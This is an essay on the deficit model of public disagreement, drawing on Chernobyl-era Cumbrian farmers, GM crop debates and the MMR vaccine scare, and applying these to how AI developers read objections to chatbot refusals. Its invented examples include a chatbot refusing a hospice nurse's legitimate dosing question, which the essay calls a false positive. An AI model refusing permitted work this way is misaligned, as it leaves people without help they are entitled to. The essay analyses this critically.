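# The deficit model and how AI developers interpret disagreement with their systems

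## What the deficit model is and how it can be tested

The deficit model is the assumption that people object to a technology because they lack knowledge, and that information will win them over. Critics of the assumption in research on the public understanding of science coined the term in the late 1980s and have mostly used it as a criticism. Scientists and officials have explained opposition to nuclear power, pesticides, vaccines and genetically modified (GM) crops this way, and some AI researchers explain public doubts about AI similarly.

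AI developers, meaning the companies that train and release AI models and the staff who decide how those models behave, also have to choose how to explain disagreement. Some users resent refusals, which occur when a model declines a request or a safeguard blocks it or passes it to a weaker model. The people developers pay to rate model outputs often disagree with each other. Some outside experts think that alignment, the work of making a model behave as people intend and want, has gone wrong. In each case, the staff must decide whether the objector has misunderstood something or has a point. Someone who holds the deficit model will start by assuming a misunderstanding.

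### Where the idea came from

The deficit model claims that people object because they are ignorant and that information removes the objection. Either claim can be wrong on its own. People may be ignorant but object for some other reason, or they may object out of ignorance and still dismiss the correction. In the classical version, according to Wang's *Dismantling the deficit model of science communication*, experts also expect the facts they hand down to raise trust in science.

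Meyer, in the 2016 essay *In Science Communication, why does the Idea of a Public Deficit Always Return?*, separates three claims that are all called the deficit model. From weakest to strongest, they are that the general public knows too little science, that people who know little science appreciate it less, and that opposition to a particular technology comes from ignorance. Hardly anyone disputes the first. The sociologist Brian Wynne (2006), in *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science*, wrote that critics of the model had always accepted that scientists, like everyone else, have gaps in their knowledge, and had only denied that these gaps explain the opposition. A survey showing that the public knows little science therefore does not settle whether ignorance explains opposition.

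The attitude is much older than the label. Meyer finds it in Thomas Sprat's 1667 history of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, which describes a "philosophical war" on ignorance and false opinions. Its modern form developed in the 1970s in debates over nuclear power. Engineers compared the radiation dose from a normally running plant with the danger of driving a car, and concluded that a frightened public had misjudged the risk. Wynne objects that the engineers counted only deaths from routine emissions. Many opponents were worried about waste, weapons, uranium mining or civil liberties, and understanding routine emissions better would not have eased those worries. J. H. Fremlin applied the deficit model in a 1985 book on the risks of power production, attributing worry about nuclear energy to "ignorance fed with well-meant misinformation".

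Critics usually blame the Royal Society's report of the same year, *The Public Understanding of Science*, also known as the Bodmer report. Wynne reads it as assuming that no rational, informed person could disagree with what science endorsed. Nerlich (2017), in *Digging for the roots of the deficit model*, reread the report and could not find this assumption. The Royal Society came close to disclaiming it, writing that better understanding would improve public decisions, "not because the 'right' decisions would then be made", but because informed decisions tend to be better than uninformed ones. A reader pointed Nerlich to another passage that is closer to Wynne's reading. It says that people who know more science give more support to basic research, and concludes that scientists need to explain better what basic research is for. Together, the passages fit the claim that knowledge leads to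 appreciation, but they do not show the Royal Society explaining away dissent, so Wynne's reading looks too harsh.

Who coined the name is also disputed. In a 1993 footnote, Wynne claimed to have coined it in a draft paper for a workshop at Lancaster in May 1988. Robin Millar and Wynne set out the idea in an article published in 1988, and the physicist John Ziman wrote of "a simple deficit model" in 1991. Other writers credit a much later article by Wynne, but Nerlich could not find the label in it. One of Nerlich's readers associated the model with Jon Miller's American surveys of scientific literacy, which began before the Royal Society published its report. Nerlich found no empirical study from the years when the critics named the model that showed scientists held it, though such studies came later.

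The record of the early research was also lopsided. A British programme funded eleven projects on public understanding between 1987 and 1990. Martin Bauer, who took part, recalled that some members were barely on speaking terms because they disagreed over whether to collect numerical data or conduct interviews. In 1989, a summary of the survey work in *Nature* tentatively reported that better-informed people tended to be more positive about science. The book that later summed up the programme left out the three projects with numerical data, including a national survey of adults, and for years afterwards the two camps read different evidence.

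### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

The best-known case from interview research concerns hill farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after the Chernobyl reactor accident of April 1986. *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (Wynne, 1992) draws on long interviews with these farmers.

In May 1986 thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium out of the Chernobyl cloud and onto the British uplands. Scientists and ministers dismissed the effects as negligible. On 20 June the government suddenly banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in several areas, including Cumbria. Scientists said the ban would last about three weeks. Farmers could accept this because few hill lambs are ready for sale before late August. After three weeks the government extended it indefinitely over a smaller area. In Cumbria the restricted zone shrank from about 500 farms to 150 within three months, and those 150 were still under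 restriction when Wynne published.

The farmers could now either mark their contaminated lambs and sell them at collapsed prices, or keep them and run out of grass. The scientists advised them to wait, saying contamination would soon fall. It stayed high, and farmers who had followed the advice discovered that they had missed the period in which they had to sell to qualify for compensation.

The scientists had based their model on the wrong soil, alkaline clay, which binds caesium chemically so that plants cannot take it up. On clay, a lamb eats contaminated grass once and then recovers. Upland soil is acid peat, where caesium stays mobile, so the roots take it up again and the lambs eat it again the next season. Scientists had studied physical properties of peat such as erosion, but not how mobile caesium is in it, and they took about two years to find the mistake.

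On other points the farmers knew better at the time. Scientists spread bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on test plots and fenced sheep in on them to see whether contamination fell. The farmers told them that hill sheep are used to roaming open fell and would lose condition if fenced in, which would ruin the comparison. The scientists went ahead and later quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given. Officials also advised keeping lambs longer on the cleaner valley pasture, but valley grass is a hill farm's scarcest resource, and one farmer said the flock would reduce it "to a desert in days". One official's suggestion of straw as feed met with general disbelief. The farmers had local knowledge, meaning relevant knowledge that objectors have from experience and the experts lack.

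Neither the farmers nor the scientists were entirely right about where the caesium came from. Many farmers privately believed that it came from Sellafield, the nuclear complex next door, where a reactor fire in 1957 had spread fallout over much the same hills. Scientists said that the samples matched Chernobyl fallout instead. Caesium-134 decays much faster than caesium-137, so the older Sellafield caesium should contain about ten parts caesium-137 to one part caesium-134, compared with about two to one in fresh Chernobyl fallout. The scientists later admitted that only about half of the caesium had come from Chernobyl and that the rest came from other sources, including old weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

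When the interviewers asked why they doubted the isotope evidence, many farmers started talking about the secrecy around the 1957 fire. This was their answer, though Wynne's team at first thought they were dodging the question. The same authorities had misled the farmers before, and had just been confidently wrong about the three weeks without admitting it. The farmers' reason was distrust, meaning doubt about whether an institution is honest, competent or accountable, rather than doubt about a particular fact. They had good grounds for it, but it still led some of them to a conclusion that was at best half true.

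Wynne also explains the conflict as each side defending its "social identity". *Woolly thinking in the field*, a review in Times Higher Education, doubted that this adds much, and the events make sense without it. The study covers one community, in a crisis where the experts made unusually large mistakes, so it cannot show how often objectors turn out to be right. It also doesn't test whether good information persuades people, because much of the information the farmers received was bad.

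### What surveys find about knowledge and attitudes

The best early source on the general pattern is *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* by Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008), who pooled 193 national surveys carried out in 40 countries from 1989 onwards. The surveys tested knowledge with true-or-false questions, such as whether lasers work by focusing sound waves, and included questions on attitudes, such as whether modern science does more harm than good. For each survey, Allum and colleagues estimated how strongly knowledge predicted attitude among people of the same age, gender and education.

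The average coefficient was 0.08, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 would mean, roughly, that knowledge completely determines attitude. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one thing that goes with variation in the other. These figures are standardized regression coefficients with controls, so squaring them only approximates that share, which is about 0.6 percent for 0.08. The coefficient for general knowledge of science and general attitudes to it was 0.14, or about 2 percent, so scores on a general-science quiz leave about 98 percent of the variation in those attitudes unexplained.

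Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues repeated the exercise in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (2024), using a survey of 149,014 people in 144 countries. Their estimate was 0.158 after controls, and the relationship was positive in every country except Morocco.

| Knowledge and attitude compared | Coefficient | Squared |
|---|---|---|
| All types pooled (Allum and colleagues) | 0.08 | 0.6% |
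| General knowledge, attitude to science in general (Allum and colleagues) | 0.14 | 2.0% |
| General knowledge, attitude to GM food (Allum and colleagues) | 0.03 | 0.1% |
| Biology knowledge, attitude to GM food (Allum and colleagues) | 0.07 | 0.5% |
| Science literacy, attitude to science in general (Sturgis and colleagues) | 0.158 | 2.5% |

The two GM rows are sums of coefficients published by Allum and colleagues, who treat the first sum as practically zero. They write that relevant knowledge "restores" the relationship to about its usual strength in the second, but this overstates the result, because the sum is half the usual 0.14. Knowledge of the subject is still more strongly related to attitudes than general knowledge is, as one would expect if some objections rest on particular false beliefs.

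The relationship is small but robust. When Allum and colleagues added 200 imaginary results of exactly zero to allow for surveys they might have missed, the average fell only to 0.05. Crude measures also tend to lower such figures, and the 2024 literacy scale was very crude. One of its three questions was whether the respondent had ever heard of a vaccine. But neither study establishes the direction of influence, since people who like science may simply read more about it. A correlation across people also does not show what happens when someone gives a sceptic information. Sturgis and colleagues describe the support for the deficit model from studies that did provide information as mixed at best.

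Averages can also hide opposite effects in different groups. If knowledge makes one political camp more worried about a risk and the other less worried, the average effect will be near zero, and teaching everyone more will widen the split. Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues reported a pattern like this in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks* (2012). The Americans who scored highest on science literacy and numeracy disagreed most along cultural lines. Sturgis and colleagues, reviewing this and related work, write that the effect of knowledge can be zero or negative among conservatives or religious people even where it is positive for the population as a whole. One reading is that able people use what they know to defend what their side already believes.

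Sturgis and Allum (2004) defended a modest role for knowledge. They used survey methods to test hypotheses from both the deficit model and its critics, who had tended to leave such methods to their opponents. They concluded that knowledge clearly matters for attitudes to science, but in combination with other things and not in the simple way the deficit model supposes. That position has held up better than either extreme. Dietram Scheufele, who studies science communication at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, called the model "thoroughly discredited" in the European Science-Media Hub's *Interview with Prof Dietram A. Scheufele on the challenges of science communication* in July 2026. This is a fair judgement of the model's remedy, giving people more information, on polarised topics, but it goes beyond the surveys if it means that knowledge in general doesn't matter.

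### Why experts keep returning to it

Scientists have not given up the model. In a 2014 survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which Wang cites, 84 percent called the public's lack of scientific knowledge a major problem for science. For *Indifferent, Dogmatic or Pragmatic* (2025), Pandey, Sbalchiero and colleagues interviewed 205 physicists and biologists in India, Italy, Britain and the United States. They found that scientists no longer see the public as uniform, but that most still prefer to educate it through one-way communication.

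Simis, Madden and colleagues (2016), in *The lure of rationality*, give four reasons why the deficit model persists. Scientists learn to change their minds when the evidence changes, and they expect other people to do the same. Their degrees rarely include any training in how people form opinions. Many of them see the public as a separate and lesser group. The model also suits policymakers, because existing schools can teach more science and politicians of both parties can support that, whereas nobody knows how to legislate for trust or values.

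Data on two of the reasons come from a survey of scientists at one large American research university. The survey asked what "the public" brought to mind, and about three-quarters of the coded responses treated the public as people other than the respondent. About 18 percent were openly negative (one was "Most people are idiots"), while 12 percent counted the respondent as part of the public. Scientists with a higher opinion of the social sciences were also less inclined to the deficit model, at least about nanotechnology. That link is weak. It is statistically significant only at the loose 10 percent level and adds 1.4 percentage points to the variation explained, so attitudes to social science predict belief in the deficit model about as weakly as knowledge predicts attitudes to science. Simis and colleagues propose sending scientists on social science courses, and they note the irony that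 this assumes scientists hold the wrong view because they lack information.

Their list leaves out a simpler reason. Objectors are sometimes mistaken, and an expert who has corrected many such mistakes will expect the next objection to be mistaken too.

### From "lack of knowledge" to "lack of trust"

In 2000 a committee of the House of Lords officially dropped the deficit model and called for dialogue with the public. Wynne (2006) argues that institutions gave up the model and then brought it back with a different deficit. They now said the public lacked trust, which more transparency and explanation would restore. Or they said the public did not understand that science is uncertain, that scientists are not responsible for how others use their work, or how large the benefits would be. In each version the fault lies with the public, and nobody asks whether the institution has done something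 to deserve the reaction.

The claim that the public misunderstands uncertainty can be checked against what people say in interviews. Robert May, then the British government's chief scientific adviser, said that people wrongly expected life to be free of risk and mistook scientific debate for weakness. Wynne responds with interview studies in which people took it for granted that nobody could foresee everything. They asked for an admission of this, a plan for surprises from someone they could hold to account, and a say in what the technology was for. Teaching them more about uncertainty would not have met any of these requests.

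The most important version of the deficit model here is "lack of trust", because it sounds as if the institution is admitting fault. Whether it is depends on what the institution does next. The Cumbrian farmers distrusted officials who had been wrong and had not said so. A ministry that took this seriously would have published its mistakes and let the farmers help design the trials, whereas one that only wanted to regain trust would have hired a better spokesman.

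Wynne's argument has a weakness, though. If every explanation based on what the public knows, thinks or feels counts as another deficit explanation, the critic can never be shown to be wrong, and cases in which people really are misinformed are overlooked. The solution is to identify the kind of disagreement before deciding who is at fault.

### Four sources of disagreement

Most disagreement with AI systems comes from four sources, which call for different responses. The examples are invented, and in each one a user objects to a chatbot's refusal.

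A factual disagreement is one that would end if both sides accepted the same facts. Suppose a user asks how to mix bleach with an ammonia-based cleaner for a stubborn stain. The chatbot declines, and she complains about being treated like a child. Then she reads that the mixture gives off a poisonous gas and drops the complaint, as the deficit model predicts.

**Different values.** A value disagreement remains even when both sides agree on the facts, because they want different things or rank them differently. Suppose an experienced climber asks a chatbot to plan a solo winter ascent, and it will only discuss guided trips. He and the developer both know the death rate, but he thinks an adult may take the risk, and the developer would rather not help. Sending him the accident statistics again will annoy him without changing his mind.

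**Distrust.** A user asks a chatbot to help her draft a complaint to a regulator about how the chatbot's developer handles personal data. The chatbot declines and cites a policy on legal advice. The policy may be genuine and may apply to every company alike, but the user suspects that it protects the developer and cannot check. A longer explanation from the developer would give her another statement she cannot verify, but an outside audit might help.

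A hospice nurse asks a chatbot about a morphine dose that would kill most people, and it refuses to answer. Her patient has taken opioids for months and tolerates far more than someone new to them. She has this local knowledge from her work, but whoever wrote the rule behind the refusal was thinking of the general public. The knowledge deficit here is the developer's. The refusal is a false positive, a harmless request that a safeguard treats as dangerous.

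Real disputes mix these. The Cumbrian farmers had local knowledge about grazing, sound reasons for distrust and a partly mistaken belief about Sellafield, and often the same farmer had all three. A developer may also be unable to tell the nurse from someone lying about being a nurse. It can then accept everything she says about morphine and still refuse, and the argument becomes one about values, namely how many honest users to turn away to stop one dishonest one.

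### Four questions for each case

To find out whether the deficit model fits a particular dispute, one needs evidence on four questions.

1. **How did the experts explain the disagreement?** What they did is often better evidence than what they said. An institution that talks about dialogue and spends its budget on leaflets has diagnosed ignorance. One that diagnoses distrust and offers only better messages has done much the same.

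2. **What did the objectors themselves say?** Open interviews serve better than surveys with fixed answers, since whoever writes the answers has already decided what the dispute is about. Public statements can mislead as well. The Cumbrian farmers kept their suspicions about Sellafield out of media interviews, partly because relatives and neighbours worked there. Officials who took the silence for agreement would have been wrong.

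3. **Did information change minds?** The good evidence compares the same people before and after, or gives the information to some people at random and withholds it from others. It also matters what changed. Wang cites studies in which people who learned that alcohol causes cancer did update their beliefs and went on drinking as before. The deficit model passes only if the objection rested on a false or missing belief and went away once someone supplied the true one.

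4. **What else changed minds?** Candidates include money, an apology, a right of veto, an outside inspector, or a change in the rule that people were objecting to. Institutions often offer several at once, together with information, and then nobody can say which of them worked. Sometimes nobody makes the offer at all. A representative of the Cumbrian farmers' union told Wynne's team: "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!" The scientists never tried it on the source of the caesium while the quarrel was at its height, so whether candour would have won the farmers over remains a guess.

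## GM crops: when more information did not bring acceptance

European officials tried to prevent opposition to GM crops before the crops arrived. By 1990 they required companies to get permission before field-testing or selling a GM organism, and they and the industry hoped this would settle any public concern. But a controversy began in 1996, when the first shiploads of GM soya and maize arrived from the United States. The European Union stopped approving new GM products in April 1998, its environment ministers set up a de facto moratorium in June 1999, and large food retailers promised to keep GM products out of at least their own brands.

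Marris, Wynne and colleagues (2001) tell this history in *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe*. For the project, called PABE and funded by the European Commission, they studied officials and companies as well as the public, so they can compare experts' explanations with the reasons ordinary people gave.

### How officials and companies explained the opposition

The PABE team interviewed people involved in the dispute in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain, read their documents and sat in on their meetings. Many of those in government, science and industry thought the main problem was the public's ignorance of the science.

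Their favourite evidence came from Eurobarometer, the European Commission's opinion survey. One true-or-false item stated that ordinary tomatoes contain no genes while GM tomatoes do. Officials and others often told the team that 70 percent of Europeans believed this. In the 1999 survey, 35 percent believed it, 35 percent gave the right answer and 30 percent said they did not know. Whoever started the story had probably counted the "don't know" answers as false beliefs.

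The same circles compared risks, as nuclear engineers had in the 1970s, and said that driving to work was far more dangerous than eating GM food. They also pointed out that people had once feared trains and cars but later got used to them. Marris and colleagues object that this history is incomplete, because governments heavily regulated cars and drivers along the way, and some of the early fears, such as pedestrian deaths, came true.

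The publicity reflected this diagnosis. Biotechnology companies explained that farmers had been altering plants for thousands of years. A Nestlé foundation put on an exhibition to "de-dramatise the debate". Its sponsors' key question was what Neolithic farming and genetic engineering have in common.

When ignorance did not seem to explain everything, officials cited "other" factors, usually meaning religious unease about moving genes between species. They regarded this unease as private and not open to argument. At meetings run by scientists, officials or companies, the organisers almost always cut off people who raised wider political questions and told them that this was not the place. Campaigners against GM food shared much of this picture of the public. Some focused on possible health risks because they too assumed that consumers cared mainly about themselves.

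### What people said in the focus groups

Between September 1998 and the autumn of 1999, the team held 70 discussions with 55 groups, 432 people in all. It recruited eleven groups in each country and made them as varied as it could, including churchgoers, unemployed people, parents of young children and rural residents. In the main round, the moderator spent the first half-hour on food and farming in general without mentioning GM. The moderator then introduced a dictionary definition of GM, some examples and, near the end, short arguments from a regulator, a company and an environmental organisation. The team deliberately gave out little information because it wanted to learn what people already considered relevant.

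Participants knew little about genetics, as the officials had said, and readily admitted it. But few of their worries depended on a mistake about genetics. They asked why anyone needed GM crops, who would benefit, who had decided to develop them and who would be responsible if something unforeseen went wrong. Marris and colleagues point out that these questions would all remain even if everyone knew that tomatoes contain genes.

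People supported their doubts with everyday knowledge, such as that bees fly from field to field and that workers do not follow every rule. Most often they cited the record of the institutions in charge, especially on BSE, or mad cow disease. British ministers had told the public that beef was safe, then announced in March 1996 that BSE was probably linked to a fatal human disease. This gave people a reason for distrust that teaching them genetics would not address.

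The team listed ten beliefs about the public that it considered mistaken, the first being that ignorance causes opposition to GM crops. Several of the others arose because officials correctly noticed what people said or wanted but misread the reason.

| What officials and companies believed | What the groups said |
|---|---|
| People are either for GM or against it | The same person often argued both ways, sometimes in one statement |
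| People accept medical uses because they benefit personally | Benefit counted, but so did better testing, monitoring and information, and some medical uses still worried them |
| People want labels so that they can choose what they eat | They also wanted to boycott companies, to trace harm later and to see that nobody was hiding anything |
| People think GM is unnatural and other farming natural | They called pesticides and conventional breeding unnatural as well |
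| People trusted regulators until BSE | They regarded BSE as typical of how regulators behave |
| People demand zero risk | They took uncertainty for granted and objected when officials denied it |
| Europeans selfishly ignore the hungry | They liked the idea of helping poor countries and doubted that companies would do it |

One group in each country consisted of people with a high level of scientific education. These groups provide the project's most direct test of the deficit model, because if ignorance of science explained the doubts about GM crops, their members should have had fewer doubts. Marris and colleagues report few significant differences between any of the groups. This suggests that ignorance did not explain the doubts, but the evidence is limited because the five scientific groups had only 37 members in total and the team had excluded anyone trained in fields close to GM research.

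The study has other limits. Focus groups cannot show how common a view is. Because the moderators handed out so little information, the project cannot show what good information would have done. Members of environmental groups did not take part, so the fiercest opponents were probably missing. Wynne was already a leading critic of the deficit model, and the authors concede that calling the officials' beliefs "myths" oversimplifies them. A deeper problem is that the reasons people give for an attitude may not be what caused it. Someone who dislikes the idea of GM food may cite BSE because it is a respectable argument.

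### The "GM Nation?" debate

On the recommendation of an advisory commission, the British government held a public debate in 2003 on whether farmers should grow GM crops commercially. The debate, called "GM Nation?", ran from 3 June to 18 July. Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues (2006), in *On evaluating the GM Nation?*, call it an unprecedented experiment for the country. This was downstream involvement, meaning that the public is consulted only once a technology is in use, as GM crops already were abroad. Upstream involvement would have meant consulting the public before anyone had settled what the crops were for, the question that the PABE groups kept raising.

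*Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005) describes the format. Nine workshops in late 2002 were meant to let ordinary people set the questions. The following summer, about 1,000 people attended six large national meetings, local authorities and other bodies hosted about 40 more, and voluntary groups organised over 600. The organisers estimated total attendance at 20,000 and collected 36,553 questionnaires.

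Anyone could come to a meeting, so the organisers also recruited 77 members of the public, in ten groups, to check whether the people who chose to attend differed from everyone else. These groups met twice, two weeks apart, and completed the questionnaire both times. Between the two sessions, members read whatever they liked about GM, including official material, and kept diaries.

Among the active participants, just over half never wanted GM crops grown in Britain under any circumstances. The 77 were less sure, and wanted more trials, firm regulation and benefits for society before anyone went ahead. Their concerns grew over the two weeks, and the debate's Steering Board concluded that the more people engage with GM, "the harder their attitudes and more intense their concerns". This became the debate's best-known result because the deficit model predicts the opposite.

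The 77 grew more worried about all the commonly mentioned risks, and more convinced that nobody knew enough about long-term effects on health. They also became more convinced of the medical benefits and slightly more inclined to think that GM could help developing countries, but their worries grew faster. The exercise was not a clean test of the effect of information. Coghlan (2003), in *UK public strongly rejects GM foods*, quotes the Board's admission that most of the 77 relied on second-hand accounts of research, "often from interested parties". No comparison group went without the reading, and two weeks of summer newspapers alone could have affected the participants' views.

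The organisers had also used the 77 to argue that the wider public shared the activists' values. Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend disputed this in a letter to *Nature*. According to The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*, the organisers then played the claim down and stressed what the groups showed about changing views.

The official evaluators commissioned a better check just after the debate ended, a representative survey of 1,363 members of the British public. Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005), in *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making*, compared it with the open questionnaires and found that the debate had overstated the opposition. *GM Food*, published by Ipsos, reports that 36 percent opposed GM food, 13 percent supported it and 39 percent did neither. Yet 85 percent thought too little was known about the long-term effects on health,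 so most people shared the activists' main worry, though not their firmness.

The debate's budget did not cover an evaluation, so Rowe and colleagues worked unpaid, and they received the list of objectives only after the first workshop. They considered most of the objectives too vague to measure. Participants enjoyed the large meetings and mostly thought them fairly run, but the whole exercise had too little time. The government later set its policy on other grounds, with no clear input from the debate. Many participants had suspected from the start that ministers would ignore them, so this outcome probably deepened their distrust.

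Even so, the Steering Board described "almost a longing" among participants to be better informed, by sources they could trust. People who ask for facts do feel some kind of deficit, and the experiments show what happens when people are given more information.

### Experiments with information

Scholderer and Frewer's *The biotechnology communication paradox* (2003) is the nearest thing to a test of the industry's leaflets. They gave European consumers different kinds of information about GM foods and then let them choose between products. None of the material improved attitudes. People who had read it chose the GM product less often than people who had read nothing, probably because the reading reminded them of doubts they already had.

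In *Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods*, Frewer, Scholderer and Bredahl (2003) tested whether the source of information mattered by attributing it to different organisations, using 1,405 consumers in Denmark, Germany, Italy and Britain. The source made very little difference. People seemed to trust a source more or less according to what they already thought of GM food. This counts against the account given by PABE's participants, who said that their distrust came first. It does not refute them, because doubting the sender of a leaflet is a smaller matter than remembering how a government handled BSE, but it is a reason not to take every claim of distrust at face value.

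The best evidence for the deficit model comes from *Modifying attitudes about modified foods* (2019), by McPhetres, Rutjens and colleagues. They surveyed people in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands and found that knowledge of GM technology predicted a favourable attitude, even after accounting for general knowledge of science. In a five-week experiment, students who learned the science behind GM food came to view it more favourably, were more willing to eat it and thought it less dangerous.

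*Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least* (Fernbach, Light and colleagues, 2019) seems at first to support the deficit model. The researchers asked a representative sample of American adults how strongly they opposed GM food and how well they thought they understood it, then tested their knowledge. FoodNavigator-USA's *To convince Americans GMOs are safe, stakeholders must first convince them to* (2019) reports that the test had 15 true-or-false questions and that 93 percent of respondents had some concern about GM food. People with more extreme opposition scored lower on the test but rated their own understanding higher. The pattern was similar in France and Germany, and for gene therapy, but it did not appear for climate change.

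That finding fits half of the deficit model. The strongest opponents did lack knowledge, but the study did not try to supply it, and people who think they already understand a subject are hard to teach. Like the surveys of general knowledge, the study shows only a correlation, not that ignorance caused the opposition. It also does not contradict PABE, whose participants were mostly ambivalent and knew that they knew little. Fernbach and colleagues were describing the strongest opponents, whom PABE hardly covered.

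Differences in study design could explain most of the remaining conflict. The consumers in Scholderer and Frewer's study read a little material about a product, whereas the students had weeks to learn how the technique works. That is long enough to correct misconceptions about genetics, while someone reading a leaflet mostly has to trust whoever wrote it.

The audiences also differed, because European consumers had lived through a public quarrel about GM food and many Americans had not. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports that 71 percent of Americans had heard little or nothing about GM food, though 39 percent thought it a risk to health. Its researchers found that a former critic's account of changing his mind could persuade people, but cautioned that many in their audience had held no strong view. In ASU Now's *ASU study finds that touting safety of GMOs just riles those who* (2019),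 the marketing researcher Naomi Mandel describes three online surveys of about 900 people, sorted by how strongly they favoured or opposed GM food. A typical official message saying that independent scientists had found no risk to health antagonised the firm opponents.

The studies also measured different outcomes. McPhetres and colleagues asked students for their opinions after teaching them, and students can usually guess which opinion a course favours. Choosing a product is a harder test. Since no experiment has varied the length of the teaching, the audience and the outcome one at a time, nobody knows how much each matters. The most likely explanation is that patient teaching helps people who are uncertain and curious, while brief reassurance does little for them and can annoy people who have made up their minds.

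### Are the objections moral?

Safety messages may also fail because some opponents are not thinking about safety at all. Scott, Inbar and Rozin made this case in *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States* (2016). In their survey, 64 percent of Americans opposed GM food. Of these opponents, 71 percent agreed that it should be prohibited however great the benefits and however small the risks, which makes them about 45 percent of the whole sample. These "absolutists" also found the thought of eating GM food more disgusting than other people did. If Scott and colleagues are right, nearly half the country disagrees with the industry over values, and no fact could settle that disagreement.

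Royzman, Cusimano and colleagues replied in *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* (2020) that people oppose GM food because of the consequences they expect from it. They had questioned the role of disgust in an earlier paper. The survey question is a poor test of whether opposition is absolutist, because it asks people to imagine GM food with tiny risks and large benefits. Someone who does not believe such food exists may ignore the instruction and judge the food they think is on sale. That person would look like an absolutist but would actually disagree about the facts, or distrust whoever promises that the risks are small.

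The European evidence supports Royzman and colleagues. Concern about crossing species boundaries came up in the PABE groups, but it did not dominate even among practising Catholics, and it usually led to a practical question about how anyone could predict what a new organism would do. Just over half of the active participants in "GM Nation?" wanted a permanent ban, which suggests absolute opposition, but they had chosen to join a debate about GM and may not represent the public. Almost all the others named conditions under which they would accept the crops. A minority surely objects to GM crops absolutely, but 45 percent is probably an overestimate.

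### Labels in Vermont

In July 2016 Vermont became the only American state to make companies label GM food. Many in the food industry had fought such laws, arguing that shoppers would read a label as a warning. Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk tested this in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (2018), using 7,871 survey responses from Vermont and the rest of the country. They measured how opposition changed in Vermont after the labels appeared and subtracted the change elsewhere to keep national news from distorting the result. Opposition in Vermont fell by 19 percent relative to the rest of the country.

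The method assumes that opinion in Vermont would otherwise have changed as it did in the other states, which is open to doubt. Vermonters had just won a long political fight over labelling, and opposition may have softened for that reason alone. Congress also overrode the state law within weeks, so the study cannot show whether the effect would have lasted. It would be difficult to repeat in the United States because the national standard that followed in 2018 leaves no unlabelled state to compare. *Shaping Consumer Perceptions of Genetically Modified Foods* (Howell, Newcomb and colleagues, 2025) describes this standard, which requires disclosure under the new word "bioengineered".

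The information on a label is not the kind the deficit model calls for, because it does not explain genetics or address safety. Shoppers may still have learned from the labels that they had been eating GM food for years without harm, and the study cannot separate the effect of learning this from the effect of having a choice. The PABE groups had asked for labels partly to have a choice and partly as a sign that the companies had nothing to hide, and Vermont's law provided both.

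People may value that control without using it. *GMO Food Labels Do Not Affect College Student Food Selection* found that students reported much the same choices with and without labels, and that even those who thought GM food dangerous and had noticed the label still picked it. If shoppers in Vermont behaved like these students, the companies lost few sales because of the labels, and the labels made GM food less unpopular, which years of explaining the science to Europeans had failed to do.

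## Vaccines: when correcting a false belief is not enough, and when information works

Few of the doubts about GM crops depended on a mistake about genetics, but the best-known objection to the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine rests on the false belief that it causes autism. This makes it the hardest case for critics of the deficit model, because if information ever persuades people, it should do so here.

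### The scare in Britain

In 1998 the gastroenterologist Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* on 12 children who had bowel disease and autism or a related disorder. The parents of eight blamed the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, having noticed changes in behaviour an average of six days after the injection. Twelve cases could at most suggest a cause. Coincidence was a likely explanation, because parents who see an autistic child regress typically report it shortly after the first birthday, about when children receive MMR. Wakefield nevertheless told a press conference that children should have three separate vaccines over 12 months until researchers had studied the possible link.

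Much larger studies then found no link. The philosopher Maya Goldenberg describes in *Public Misunderstanding of Science?* how the paper was discredited. In 2004 the journalist Brian Deer exposed Wakefield's financial conflicts of interest, including money from a lawyer for parents suing vaccine makers, and most of the co-authors withdrew their interpretation of the data. In 2010 Wakefield lost his medical licence and *The Lancet* retracted the paper. The following year Deer reported that Wakefield had fabricated data.

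The figures below show how many children in England had received MMR by their second birthday. They come from a minister's answer to the UK Parliament and from NHS Digital.

| Year (April to March) | Uptake |
|---|---|
| 1997–98 | 90.8% |
| 1998–99 | 88.3% |
| 2000–01 | 87.4% |
| 2001–02 | 84.1% |
| 2002–03 | 81.8% |
| 2003–04 (lowest) | 79.9% |
| 2013–14 (highest) | 92.7% |

Uptake fell at first, then hardly changed for two years, and fell fastest in 2001–02. Press coverage was heavy in the early 2000s, partly because of a rumour that the prime minister, Tony Blair, had not had his baby son vaccinated.

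The Department of Health saw misinformation as the problem and responded mainly with scientific evidence, including a list of "MMR myths". In a 2002 editorial, World Health Organization staff called the British public "misled and confused". The National Health Service did not offer separate measles, mumps and rubella vaccines, so parents who wanted them had to pay a private clinic or go abroad.

According to Anderberg, Chevalier and Wadsworth (2009), in *Anatomy of a health scare*, MMR uptake fell more among educated parents, who went from being more likely than others to accept the vaccine to being less likely. One theory of why educated people tend to be healthier is that they absorb new health information faster, which did harm in this case because the information was wrong.

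Goldenberg writes that officials expected each revelation about Wakefield to change public attitudes, and that none did. Yet vaccine uptake rose by almost 13 percentage points in the decade after its low. The discrediting of Wakefield's paper may have contributed, but so may reduced newspaper coverage and a national catch-up campaign in 2008–09, and the figures don't show how much each mattered.

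### What mothers in Brighton said

Melissa Leach, James Fairhead and colleagues studied parents in Brighton, where MMR uptake had fallen to 71 percent by early 2004. For *'MMR talk' and vaccination choices* (Poltorak, Leach and colleagues, 2005), they held long interviews with 23 mothers from one poorer and one more prosperous part of the city.

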